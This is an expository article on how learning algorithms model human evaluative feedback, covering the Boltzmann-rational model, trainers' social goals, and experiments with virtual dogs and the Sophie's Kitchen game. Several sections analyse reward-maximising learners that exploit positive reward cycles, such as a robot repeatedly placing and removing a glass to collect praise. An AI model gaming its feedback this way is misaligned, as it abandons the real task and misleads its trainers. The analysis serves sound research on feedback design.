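# Learning from human evaluative feedback when trainers have social goals

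## Evaluative feedback and what learning algorithms assume about trainers

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of how good or bad a behaviour was, without instructions on what to do instead. Praise, criticism, school grades and star ratings are examples. The person who gives the judgement is the trainer, and whoever adjusts in response is the learner, which may be a pupil, a dog, a robot or a chatbot. Machine learning researchers use such judgements when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a rule for it. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a language model's answers guide its further training.

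Most algorithms that learn from evaluative feedback treat it as a noisy measurement from a trainer who doesn't care what effect it has. But people who judge others usually do care. They want the learner to improve or to keep trying, and sometimes they want to be liked.

### A robot that lays the table

Suppose a household robot is learning to lay a dinner table, and its owner scores each attempt in an app from 1 (useless) to 5 (perfect). *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies human feedback by what the person intends, using a similar robot as an example. A score of 2 is evaluative, "put the forks on the left" is instructive, and "we keep the good glasses for guests" is descriptive because it gives background that applies to any attempt. The paper adds a category for feedback without intent, such as a grimace when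 a plate breaks.

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes demonstrations from scores and instructions by what the trainer has to do. To give a demonstration, the owner must lay the table herself while the robot watches. She can give scores and instructions without doing the task. Instructions usually concern the next action and feedback concerns a past one, but corrective feedback ("that fork belongs on the other side") has features of both, because it marks the robot's action as wrong and also identifies the right one. Comparing two attempts still counts as evaluation, because the owner picks the better table and leaves the robot to work out why it was better.

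Evaluative feedback is appealing because judging is easier than doing. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach who could never match the athlete but whose comments still help. The learner can even surpass its trainer. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people played a video game and then trained an agent by feedback alone, and the agent outplayed them.

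The drawback is that a score contains little information. A 2 could mean that the forks were missing or that the glasses were too near the edge. The robot has to infer from the score what it did well or badly, which requires an assumption about how the owner chose that score.

### Policy, reward, value and advantage

The assumptions come in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in a state *s* (the plates are out and the gripper holds a glass) and chooses an action *a* (set the glass down behind the plate). Four more terms are needed:

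- The policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*.
- The reward, r(s, a), is the number for a single step. The learner tries to accumulate as much of it as it can.
- The value is the total future reward the learner can expect: V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. Q(s, a) is the same sum when the learner takes action *a* first and then follows its policy.
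- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average.

Advantage differs from the rest because it can change when only the robot's habits change, even if the action and its consequences stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that setting the glass behind the plate leads to a total reward of 6, and setting it at the table's edge leads to 2 because it often falls. A beginner robot that chooses each placement half the time has a value of 4, so the good placement has an advantage of +2. Once the robot chooses the good placement nine times in ten, its value rises to 5.6 and the good placement's advantage falls to +0.4.

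So a designer must decide which of these quantities the owner's score measures. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that some methods treat feedback as reward, others as a forecast of value, and others as advantage. In simulations they cite, the algorithms' convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was the type the designer had assumed.

All these readings assume that behind the score is the trainer's honest opinion of how good the behaviour is for the task. We call this private judgement the task value, *u*.

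### Task value plus noise

The simplest version of the usual assumption is

f = u + ε, with E[ε] = 0.

The score *f* equals the task value plus an error ε that is zero on average. The owner may be tired or may overlook a spoon, but she is as likely to score too high as too low. Many learners fit a model to scores by minimising squared error. With enough data, this recovers the average score for each behaviour, which equals the task value if and only if the errors average zero.

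For choices, the standard version is the Boltzmann-rational model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made it the basis of a general recipe for learning from people. If a trainer chooses from a set of options, the probability that she picks option *c* is

P(c) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ and β, which is never negative, measures how reliably she picks the best one. Take two tables with task values of 4 and 3. At β = 0 the owner prefers the better table half the time, which is pure guessing. At β = 1 she prefers it 73% of the time, at β = 3 about 95%, and as β grows without limit she never errs.

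The two versions are closely related. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the standard derivation, in which a person perceives each option's value with some random error and picks the option that seems best. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the exponential formula. The errors for all options come from the same distribution, so they don't favor any option.

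To use the model on other types of feedback, a designer has to specify what the trainer's options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for. Jeon and colleagues do this even for a bare +1 or −1. The +1 stands for what the robot did and the −1 for what the trainer had expected it to do, so a +1 is evidence that the robot did at least as well as expected. The robot can then start with a range of guesses about what the trainer wants and use Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards those under which the trainer's choice was likely.

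### Why designers adopt the model

Designers use the formula largely because it is convenient. Its derivative is simple, so they can fit it to large amounts of data by standard methods, and the same equation covers comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and attempts to switch the system off.

The Boltzmann model also has theoretical justifications. Jeon and colleagues show that if a designer knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes least beyond that (it has maximum entropy). A wider margin gives a lower β. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites another justification, by Ortega and Braun. An agent that starts out indifferent and has limited effort to put into finding the best option will choose this way if it uses that effort optimally. The same paper also cites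 uses of the model outside robotics, to explain how people bet and how they look at adverts.

The noise is even useful. A perfectly reliable owner picks the better of two tables every time, whether the gap is tiny or huge, so her choices show only which table is better. An owner whose errors follow the Boltzmann model might pick the better table 73% of the time when the gap is small and 95% of the time when it is larger, so the rate also shows the size of the gap.

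Under the formula, the odds between two options are exp(β(u₁ − u₂)), so they do not depend on what other options are available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts this property in the formula's favour as a mark of coherent choice, but people may not choose this way. (*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists a violation of the property among the model's faults, but the model satisfies it.) Given two equally good tables, the model predicts an even split. If a near-copy of one is added, the model predicts a third for each, so the share of the table without a copy falls from a half to a third for no good reason. The survey describes a rival model that corrects for similar options and fitted human feedback better in its authors' experiments.

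### What Lindner and El-Assady object to

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call the assumption that people are noisy but unbiased simply wrong. They argue that a usable model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. It should be personal because a conscientious owner may grade differently from an easy-going one, and an expert can judge things that a novice cannot. It should be contextual because every judgement is made under social norms. A doctor, for example, may assess a machine's advice more carefully than someone chatting to a phone. It should be dynamic because trainers learn, tire and lose interest, while most models treat them as unchanging.

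Lindner and El-Assady's short position paper contains eighteen research questions and no experiment of its own. Designers keep to simple models because these make learning tractable, and Lindner and El-Assady expect realistic models to make learning harder.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) introduced a model that allows for systematic errors in people's choices, and it predicted human behaviour better than the standard Boltzmann-rational model. The paper argues that if the Boltzmann-rational model cannot explain what people do when the researcher knows their reward, a learner cannot use it to infer an unknown reward from their behaviour. Those experiments concerned how people act in a task, not how they score someone else's attempt. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites theoretical work by Skalse and Abate in which the Boltzmann model is robust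 to a fair range of wrong assumptions about people, while the assumption of perfect rationality is robust to none.

The model remains in use. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to an agent that is still learning its task, and describes it as a model of the inability to optimise the true reward. The word "inability" does not fit an owner who gives a botched table a 4 because she feels sorry for the robot. She sees that the table is botched and gives exactly the score she intends. Lindner and El-Assady come close to this point when they mention social norms, but their list does not include a trainer's aims.

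### Social goals

A social goal is any aim a trainer has in giving feedback other than reporting task value. Five kinds matter most, and each can affect the score. Suppose a failed attempt to set the table leaves the plates in place but the forks on the floor and the glasses missing. The owner privately thinks it deserves a 2.

- Teaching: she gives it a 1, harsher than her real opinion, because she wants the robot to stop dropping forks.
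- Encouraging: she gives it a 4 because last week the plates were on the floor too, and next month she will give the same table a 2.
- Sparing feelings: she gives it a 3 because the robot seems to have tried hard, or because the engineer who built it is standing beside her.
- Looking good: she gives it a 4 in front of guests who value generosity, or a 1 in front of guests who admire high standards.
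- Shaping how the agent treats others: here the clearest case is a faultless table, worth a 5, which she marks down to 1 because the robot pushed a child aside to reach it.

The shifts go in both directions, and several depend on things the robot may not have recorded, such as who else was in the room.

Social goals are only one source of lopsided scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists many others that involve no goal on the trainer's part, including the order in which people see the attempts, the wording of the question, and earlier examples that anchor later judgements.

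### Random error and systematic shift

Metz and colleagues list precision and unbiasedness as separate qualities of feedback, and an example with ten scores shows why. Suppose the owner watches a recording of the failed attempt on ten different days and scores it afresh each time. The table gives invented scores for two cases. In the first row, the owner only wants to report her opinion. In the second, she has the same lapses of attention but adds a point out of kindness.

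| Trainer | Ten scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reports her opinion | 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 1 | 2.0 |
| Adds a point to be kind | 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3, 4, 2 | 3.0 |

Six of the first owner's ten scores are wrong, yet their average is exactly right. Real scores would rarely cancel so neatly, but the expected error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. Single scores here stray from their average by about 0.8, so an average of ten strays by about 0.25 and an average of a thousand by about 0.025. The second owner's extra point does not shrink at all. After a thousand scores the robot would be almost certain that the failed table was worth a 3. (Even honest noise can tilt at the ends of the scale. If an attempt deserves a 1, every mistake is a mistake upwards.)

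A shift in scores does the least harm when it is the same for every attempt. If the owner added a point to every score, the ranking of the tables would stay the same, and the extra point would cancel out in the Boltzmann formula. But kind owners rarely raise every score equally. If an owner raises failures from 2 to 3 but gives a mediocre table the 3 it deserves, the scores no longer give the robot a reason to prefer the mediocre table.

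Adjusting β does not help either. A low β makes the owner's choices more random, but at any β the formula gives the worse of two tables at most a 50% chance of being picked. Suppose a child helped with the worse table, and the owner picks it in eight comparisons out of ten. A robot that assumes a Boltzmann-rational trainer must conclude that the child's table is better, by about 1.4 points if β is 1.

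## Rewards and punishments used as messages

Trainers who are teaching want the learner to improve at the task the designer cares about, which makes teaching look like the least troublesome of the five social goals, but they have different ideas of how teaching works. A dog owner who gives her dog a biscuit for coming when she calls may think of the biscuit as an incentive, expecting the dog to come again because it likes biscuits. Or she may think of it as a way of telling the dog that it did the right thing. These two ideas lead people to give out biscuits differently, and a learner that suits one kind of trainer can fail badly with the other.

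*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) turned the two ideas into hypotheses that an experiment can distinguish. Under the first, feedback as reinforcement, trainers expect the learner to treat feedback as reward and try to get as much as possible. Under the second, feedback as communication, they expect the learner to work out from the feedback which behaviour they have in mind. Suppose parents give a two-year-old sweets for using the toilet. Under the first hypothesis, they expect him to conclude that the toilet is a good source of sweets. Under the second, they expect him to conclude that using the toilet must be right, since they gave him sweets for it. The same four researchers extended the 2015 work in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019).

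Researchers can tell the hypotheses apart in tasks that take several steps, but not from a single action like using the toilet, which the child does under either hypothesis.

### Two kinds of learner

Ho and colleagues modeled two learners and asked which of them could learn from people's feedback. In both models, the feedback *f* is a number between −1 (the worst punishment) and +1 (the best treat).

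The reward-maximising learner adds feedback up. For each action it estimates

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …],

where the maximum runs over all the ways it could behave afterwards, and it takes the action with the highest total. This is the Q of the previous section, with the trainer's feedback in the place of reward and the best possible policy in the place of the current one.

The action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about a target policy π*, the behaviour that the trainer wants. After a history *h* of actions and feedback, its belief in each candidate policy is

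P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) · Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*).

The last factor is the learner's theory of the trainer. In the simplest theory, the trainer rewards actions that match the target policy and punishes those that do not. Suppose a dog at a fork has no idea whether its owner wants it to go left or right, and assumes that she praises a correct turn 90% of the time and a wrong turn 10% of the time. One praise for turning left makes the dog 90% sure that left is correct, and a second makes it almost 99% sure. Further praise can only make the dog more certain, and never makes the left turn worth repeating for its own sake.

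### A loop that pays better than the goal

Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk from the garden gate to the doorstep and then into the house. She gives +1 when the dog walks to the doorstep, −0.5 if it goes back to the gate, and +2 when it enters the house, which ends the session. This looks sensible because she rewards both correct moves, punishes the wrong one, and gives the most for reaching the goal. An action-signalling dog would learn to go inside.

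A reward-maximising dog with a discount of 0.9 compares two plans. Walking straight in is worth

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.80.

Going back and forth between gate and doorstep is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for the first lap. The next lap starts two steps later, so it counts for 0.9² = 0.81 as much, and so on. The total is

0.55 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.55 / 0.19 ≈ 2.89.

So the dog never goes inside. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, a term from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) for a series of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain.

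The margin here is narrow, and small changes to the example can remove it or widen it:

| Change to the example | Looping is worth | Finishing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 2.80 |
| Step back costs 0.6 | 2.42 | 2.80 |
| Step back costs 1 | 0.53 | 2.80 |
| Step forward earns 0.5 | 0.26 | 2.30 |
| Entering the house earns 3 | 2.89 | 3.70 |
| Discount of 0.8 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| Discount of 0.95 | 5.38 | 2.90 |

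The problem gets worse the more the dog values future rewards, because it gets the reward for going inside only once but can keep collecting rewards on the path forever. A bigger reward for going inside helps only up to a point. At a discount of 0.95, the dog would ignore even a reward of 3, since walking laps is worth 5.38 and going inside is worth 3.85. A time limit does not solve the problem either, because a dog with four steps can do one lap and then go in, which earns 3.5 (without discounting) instead of 3. The reliable fix is to make the rewards and punishments in each lap add up to zero or less. The trainer can do this by punishing the step back as heavily as she rewards the step forward, or by rewarding the step forward less.

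The household robot could have the same problem. If its owner taps "good" whenever it puts a glass on the table and a weaker "bad" whenever it takes one off, a robot that maximizes total reward could keep placing and removing the same glass, because each cycle earns more reward than punishment.

A trainer who treats feedback as a reward for the learner to collect should therefore avoid creating such loops, or eliminate them once the learner finds them, but one who treats it as a message has no reason to.

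### Training dogs on a screen

People had trained software with rewards and punishments well before these experiments. An early example is Cobot, a program that took part in a text-based online community and adjusted its behaviour to other users' rewards and punishments (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001). Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, cite that work when they call the results of such training spectacularly disappointing. Machines often lost abilities they started with, or learned behaviour that trainers neither intended nor noticed. We cannot tell why from a case like Cobot's, because users in a community may want different things from the same program, whereas every trainer in the dog experiments was given the same goal.

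In the 2015 experiments, the garden was a square of nine tiles, with the dog starting at the bottom left and the house at the top right. The four tiles at the bottom right were flowerbeds, so the correct route was up twice and then right twice. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 different dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move. They responded to each move with a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

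The researchers chose one loop in advance, in which the dog walks most of the way to the house, turns down through the flowerbeds and comes out at the start. Four of the six moves are correct (leaving a flowerbed counts as correct) and two are wrong. People's feedback for the loop totalled +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Also, 35 said a dog would rather have two scoldings and then four praises than nothing at all. The 2019 paper, which analyses the same responses further, calculated what a very patient reward-maximising dog (with a discount of 0.99) would do with each person's feedback, and in 38 of the 39 cases it would end up in a loop of some kind.

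In the 2019 analysis, only 15 of the 39 trainers rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even away from the house, and punished any step into the flowerbeds. The other eight fell into smaller groups. Neither hypothesis had predicted that trainers would reward every step on the path, and misunderstanding explains little of it, since 11 of those 16 had mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that a dog can tell path from flowerbed. Their feedback was very easy to exploit, because a dog could walk up and down the path collecting treats without being punished. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the reinforcement hypothesis than for any exact model of what the feedback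 communicates.

The slider combined physical feedback with words. A shock seems more like an incentive and "good dog" more like a message, so people might have mixed the two. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people, giving half a slider with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and the other half a slider with only words. Nearly the same number produced loops in each group, 36 of 40 with physical feedback and 35 of 40 with words.

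### What trainers did when the dog exploited them

Judging single moves by unfamiliar dogs is an odd way to teach, and trainers might stop giving loops a positive total once they get to know a learner. In the second 2015 experiment, 37 people trained one dog for eight "days". They believed the dog was responding to them, but the researchers had scripted its moves. It improved over the first five days, was perfect on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop on the eighth. Trainers had become less generous by the last day, but the loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

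For the 2019 paper, 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row before it walked the loop. Their treats for correct moves shrank as the dog improved, so their feedback was policy-dependent. This time the loop earned +0.19 on average, which is too close to zero to count as a gain. This result gives the communication hypothesis its weakest support, since a trainer who uses treats as incentives might also cut them once the dog has the habit. Ho and colleagues reply that correct moves still earned clearly positive feedback, and that shorter loops, which this dog never tried, may still have produced a net gain. They add that anyone who wanted to prevent a gain from the loop could easily have made its total negative.

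None of these dogs really learned, so none could exploit its trainer. The last three experiments used dogs that did learn. Each experiment had 180 people, 30 for each of six learning algorithms. Two algorithms were action-signalling learners, and the other four maximised reward. Of those four, two learned the value of each move by trial and error ("model-free"), and two had a map of the garden and planned ahead ("model-based"). Each type had one version with neutral expectations and one with optimistic expectations. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each. The researchers told people they would earn a bonus if the dog later did well on its own.

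People taught all six kinds of dog to keep to the path, but only the action-signalling dogs reliably learned to go into the house. The reward-maximising dogs tended to stay outside, where the treats were.

The trainers did not cut back on treats in response. In the first of these experiments, trainers of reward-maximising dogs rewarded correct moves along the path as much as trainers of action-signalling dogs did. The dogs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting treats, received slightly more than the trial-and-error dogs. The dogs sometimes moved at random, which might have hidden what they were doing, so the next experiment removed the random moves. The trainers still kept rewarding them. The final experiment replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Trainers could only praise or scold him, and the result was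 the same. On the whole, people were worse at training algorithms that were better at maximising reward.

These experiments show that people do not design their feedback for a far-sighted learner that maximises it, but they are less conclusive about what people have in mind instead. The 2015 paper notes that the two learners behave identically if the reward-maximising one gives little weight to future rewards. So a trainer who sees biscuits as an incentive and assumes that dogs ignore the future would give the same feedback as one who is sending messages. Trainers might also notice the loop but not see how to close it. Most people believed a dog would accept two scoldings for four praises, which suggests they did not think dogs ignore the future, but accepting a bargain is easier than planning a route to get it. Under all these explanations, a learner that maximises people's everyday praise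 is likely to learn the wrong thing.

### Why a lesson can outlast the trainer

*Social is special* (2017) examines how a learner should use feedback from another person. An animal that learns alone has fixed rewards, such as the taste of honey, and keeps estimating the value of actions that might lead to them.

A trainer makes other kinds of learning possible. In one of the paper's examples, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. She could treat his praise as what the paper calls reward feedback, something to collect, like honey. She could also treat it as what the paper calls value feedback, information that sharing leads to something good, perhaps lasting friendships, even if she cannot yet see what.

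Feedback can also change the daughter in different ways. In a value update, she enjoys the same things as before and only revises her estimate of what leads to them. In a reward update, her tastes change, and she comes to enjoy sharing for its own sake. Ordinary conditioning combines reward feedback with value updates.

The difference shows when the father is no longer there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the daughter has learned to give sharing a value of 1, and that after each occasion her estimate moves halfway towards whatever she received. If she was sharing for the praise, three occasions without it lower the value to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and she soon stops. Psychologists call this extinction. If she took the praise as information, she learns nothing new from its absence and the value stays at 1. It may fall later if sharing never brings her friendships, but the missing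 praise would not be the cause. If she has come to like sharing for its own sake, she needs no further reason to do it.

When the owner of the table-laying robot stops opening the app, a designer has to choose explicitly whether the software records each unscored table as a 0 or as no score. If it records a 0, the robot gradually unlearns a skill that its owner was happy with.

Value feedback also lets a learner draw conclusions about actions that nobody has judged. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair beside a kitchen counter with a butcher's knife on it, and his mother scolds him. If he asks himself why, he can see that the chair leads to the counter and the counter to the knife, and conclude that all three are bad ideas. A child who merely links the scolding to whatever is nearby has no more reason to avoid the knife than the refrigerator. Similarly, if a daughter knows that her father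 praises only the best option, she can infer from his praise for one option that the others are no better.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for a learner. It has to recognise which pleasant and unpleasant events are messages. For example, classmates who laugh at a boy for passing gas are seldom trying to advise him. The learner must then infer from the feedback what plans and goals led the trainer to give it. Changing its own tastes is riskier still, because it may come to enjoy things that harm it. Ho and colleagues therefore expect people to adopt tastes mainly from parents and from others who are visibly thriving.

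The evidence that people can do all this comes mostly from research on how children imitate. In one cited study, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, then copied what the adult had been trying to do. Researchers have rarely tested these abilities with praise and punishment, according to the paper, which describes the evidence as circumstantial. Under the paper's theory, animals seldom train one another with rewards and punishments, even though they learn readily from their surroundings, because most of them can't work out what the other animal meant.

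### Punishments that do no harm

If a punishment works as a message, it should not have to hurt. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in four experiments. In the first, people expected harmless punishments that carried a message to work as well as harmful ones. In the second, people consistently preferred the harmless kind in some situations. In the third, people readily looked for the message in a punishment and worked out what it was. In the fourth, they expected a punishment to teach more when its message was easier to infer.

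The first result fits poorly with a pure incentive theory, which predicts that a punishment will have no effect if it imposes no loss on the offender. However, the first and fourth experiments measured what people expect to work, and people could be wrong about that. The experiments still support a claim about trainers, because trainers act on what they expect.

Other work fits the same picture. In their 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues describe studies in which people who punished someone for wronging them felt satisfied only if the offender showed that they had understood the punishment as a message. They also describe a finding about people on the receiving end, which psychologists call the praise/criticism paradox. Learners usually take praise as good news about themselves and criticism as bad news. When they believe that the teacher already knows how able they are, this can reverse. Praise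 for an easy success may suggest that the teacher expected little of them, and criticism may suggest that she thinks they can do better. If praise were only a kind of pay, it would be hard to explain why its effect depends on what the teacher knows. (People draw conclusions about the punisher too, as Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, found in online experiments.)

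### Where incentives work

Incentives remain effective in many settings, and Ho and colleagues cite dozens of laboratory and field studies in which people changed one another's behaviour through rewards and punishments. Animal trainers also rely on incentives, and can teach a pigeon to peck a button by feeding it first for moving towards the button, then for touching it, and finally for pecking it. This takes constant attention, because the trainer has to make sure that the pigeon cannot earn food by walking back and forth. The problem does not arise when the trainer is teaching a single action, such as using the toilet or pressing a lever, because there is no loop to repeat.

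Reward feedback can also help when learning from experience alone would be slow. The 2017 paper describes a place where bees are usually absent but very unpleasant when present. Suppose they sting on one visit in ten and a sting counts as −10, so the average value of a visit is −1. A child who goes there three times has a 73% chance of not being stung and may decide that the place is safe. If a parent scolds her mildly on every visit, she learns roughly the right value from the start.

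A reward or punishment used as a message helps people who do not know what is wanted, but it does little for those who know and would rather do something else. In a group project, for example, everyone may know they should do their share, and some will still leave the work to others. Researchers who study punishment in such conflicts have often analyzed it in terms of losses and gains. On that view, as Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) describe it, the offender has to lose enough relative to what the punisher loses by punishing. They add that when it is unclear whether someone did wrong, a severe punishment can itself seem unfair, and they ask whether a milder one might then have advantages.

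Experiments on cooperation show the limits of messages. Earlier research had found that people cooperate more when they expect others to criticise them for not cooperating, even if the criticism carries no penalty. But later work found that disapproval sustains cooperation less well over the long term than costly punishment does (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024, *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*). The researchers drew on theories of habituation, the tendency to respond less to a repeated signal. Disapproval may work at first because it usually comes before something worse, then become less effective when nothing worse follows.

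*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* used a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After each round, some players could tell their partner how they felt. These players punished cheating partners less often than did players without this option, but they still punished them a good deal. So players punished partly to express displeasure, and telling the partner directly did not fully replace punishment. The remaining punishment may have been meant as an incentive or as revenge, or some players may have felt that words alone would not be taken seriously.

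How people interpret a reward also affects how well it works as an incentive. Ho and colleagues cite a long line of research on motivation in education, in which people became less interested in an activity when they saw rewards as an attempt to control them, and more interested when they took positive feedback as information about their competence.

Incentives were the more dependable way to teach the virtual dogs. The researchers simulated 1,000 trainers for each algorithm and each of two fixed strategies. The incentive strategy gave a large reward for reaching the house along the path and moderate punishments for entering the flowerbeds or walking backwards. It eventually taught all six kinds of dog, including the action-signalling dogs, which read feedback as a message. The signalling strategy, which also rewarded each correct step, worked mainly with the action-signalling dogs. The task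 was therefore teachable, and the human trainers failed with the reward-maximising dogs because of how they gave feedback. At least in this garden, a designer who cannot tell which strategy a trainer will use would do better with a learner that reads feedback as a message, because that kind learned under both strategies.

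## Encouragement and feedback that follows the learner's progress

A trainer who treats feedback as a message may want it to keep the learner trying as well as show which action is right. If she fears that a beginner will give up, she gives some credit for failed attempts and praises more often than she criticises. Once the learner can manage alone, it no longer needs her encouragement, so she gives less feedback. The owner of the table-laying robot gave an early table a 4, though she would give the same table a 2 a month later. When every table is perfect, she might stop opening the app.

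An owner who wasn't trying to encourage the robot could produce the same record. She might give the 4 only to report that she thought the robot had improved, and stop opening the app because she was bored.

### Teaching a virtual robot to bake a cake

Much of the early evidence comes from Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train the game's character, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. At first she acted more or less at random. She learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and adjusts the estimate after every reward.

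Trainers could communicate with Sophie only by sending a coloured bar, anywhere from full red (−1) to full green (+1), and clicking on an object to show what the message was about. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards, so they had a reason to teach well, and all but one succeeded.

The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to guide Sophie's next action. Fifteen of the 18 sent rewards to the bowl or tray while it was still empty on the shelf. In interviews, many said they were showing Sophie which object to use next. The algorithm could not detect this intent and credited each reward to whatever Sophie had just done. If Sophie had just put the eggs back on the shelf for no reason, a green bar intended to mean "now take the bowl" reinforced that action instead.

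In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (a second paper with the same main title), Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the game so that trainers could send guidance separately, and Sophie learned better on several measures. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising the pair's 2008 paper on the whole series of experiments, reports that Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. People also criticise actions that a learner has not yet taken. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the example of a child and a dog who receive strong negative feedback for what they are evidently about to do, and presents a learning algorithm redesigned to accept such warnings.

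Trainers also gave far more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8% of a person's messages were positive. Most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still making a lot of mistakes, so Sophie's improvement, the researchers' first explanation, doesn't fully account for the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues offer two other explanations. People may treat Sophie as a social being that needs encouragement, or they may stop criticising because Sophie doesn't visibly react to it. Several trainers said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback.

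However, the 69.8% may include positive feedback that wasn't meant as encouragement. A green bar on the empty bowl counts as positive even if the trainer only meant "this one next". Some of the praise may also have been accurate, because the steps of baking a cake can be done in many orders and a trainer may approve of several.

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the second point with the game Pac-Man. The study had 26 people judge recorded moves and compared their judgements with those of a program that knew one winning strategy and criticised departures from it. On one of the boards, a learner averaged 462 points with people's judgements and 444 with the program's, perhaps because people did not discourage other ways of winning. Trainers who seem lenient compared with a strict benchmark may therefore be right more often.

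In the cake experiment, the amount of feedback did not fall, although the researchers had expected it to. Trainers sent 0.77 messages per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. Many said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. They could also end the session whenever they liked, so a trainer who was tired or satisfied could stop playing instead of giving less feedback.

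A later version of the game showed more directly that trainers respond to what a learner seems to need. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), Sophie looked back and forth between objects before acting when several actions seemed equally good. Compared with trainers whose Sophie did not do this, trainers who saw this behavior gave more guidance when Sophie had many options and less when it had few.

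### The same step by a bad, alright or good dog

If feedback follows progress, trainers who have seen the learner do better or worse should respond differently to the same action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them how it behaved. The bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route.

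Each person trained one dog for three rounds. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback for its first step, on a scale from −50 to +50.

Trainers of the formerly bad dog gave that step +9.8 on average, while trainers of the good dog gave it −10.8 and trainers of the alright dog gave it −18.3. The medians were +24, −18 and −23.5, respectively.

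The difference between the bad dog and each of the others is well supported (p < 0.01 for both). The evidence that people praised the bad dog is weaker, because the average is above zero only by a one-sided test that narrowly passes. The median was +24 but the average was +9.8, so some trainers must have punished the step quite hard. The paper also does not state how many people took part. But fatigue cannot explain the difference between the dogs, because all the trainers had sat through the same number of rounds. A model in which each action has a fixed task value that trainers report with random error cannot explain it either.

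Advantage, introduced earlier as the gap between an action and what the learner would do on average, can explain why praise turned into criticism. Suppose that crossing the green tiles is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. These numbers are invented, as are the dog's habits at each stage of training:

| Stage | Crosses green / detour / shortest | Average value | Advantage of detour | Advantage of shortest route |
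|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% / 5% / 5% | 2.6 | +3.4 | +7.4 |
| Middle | 10% / 80% / 10% | 6.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Late | 5% / 5% / 90% | 9.4 | −3.4 | +0.6 |

The detour is worth 6 throughout. Early on, it is better than what the dog usually does, so a trainer who reports advantage praises it. Later, she criticises it because the dog usually does better. In the last column, praise for the shortest route tapers as the route becomes a habit, as it did for the well-placed glass earlier.

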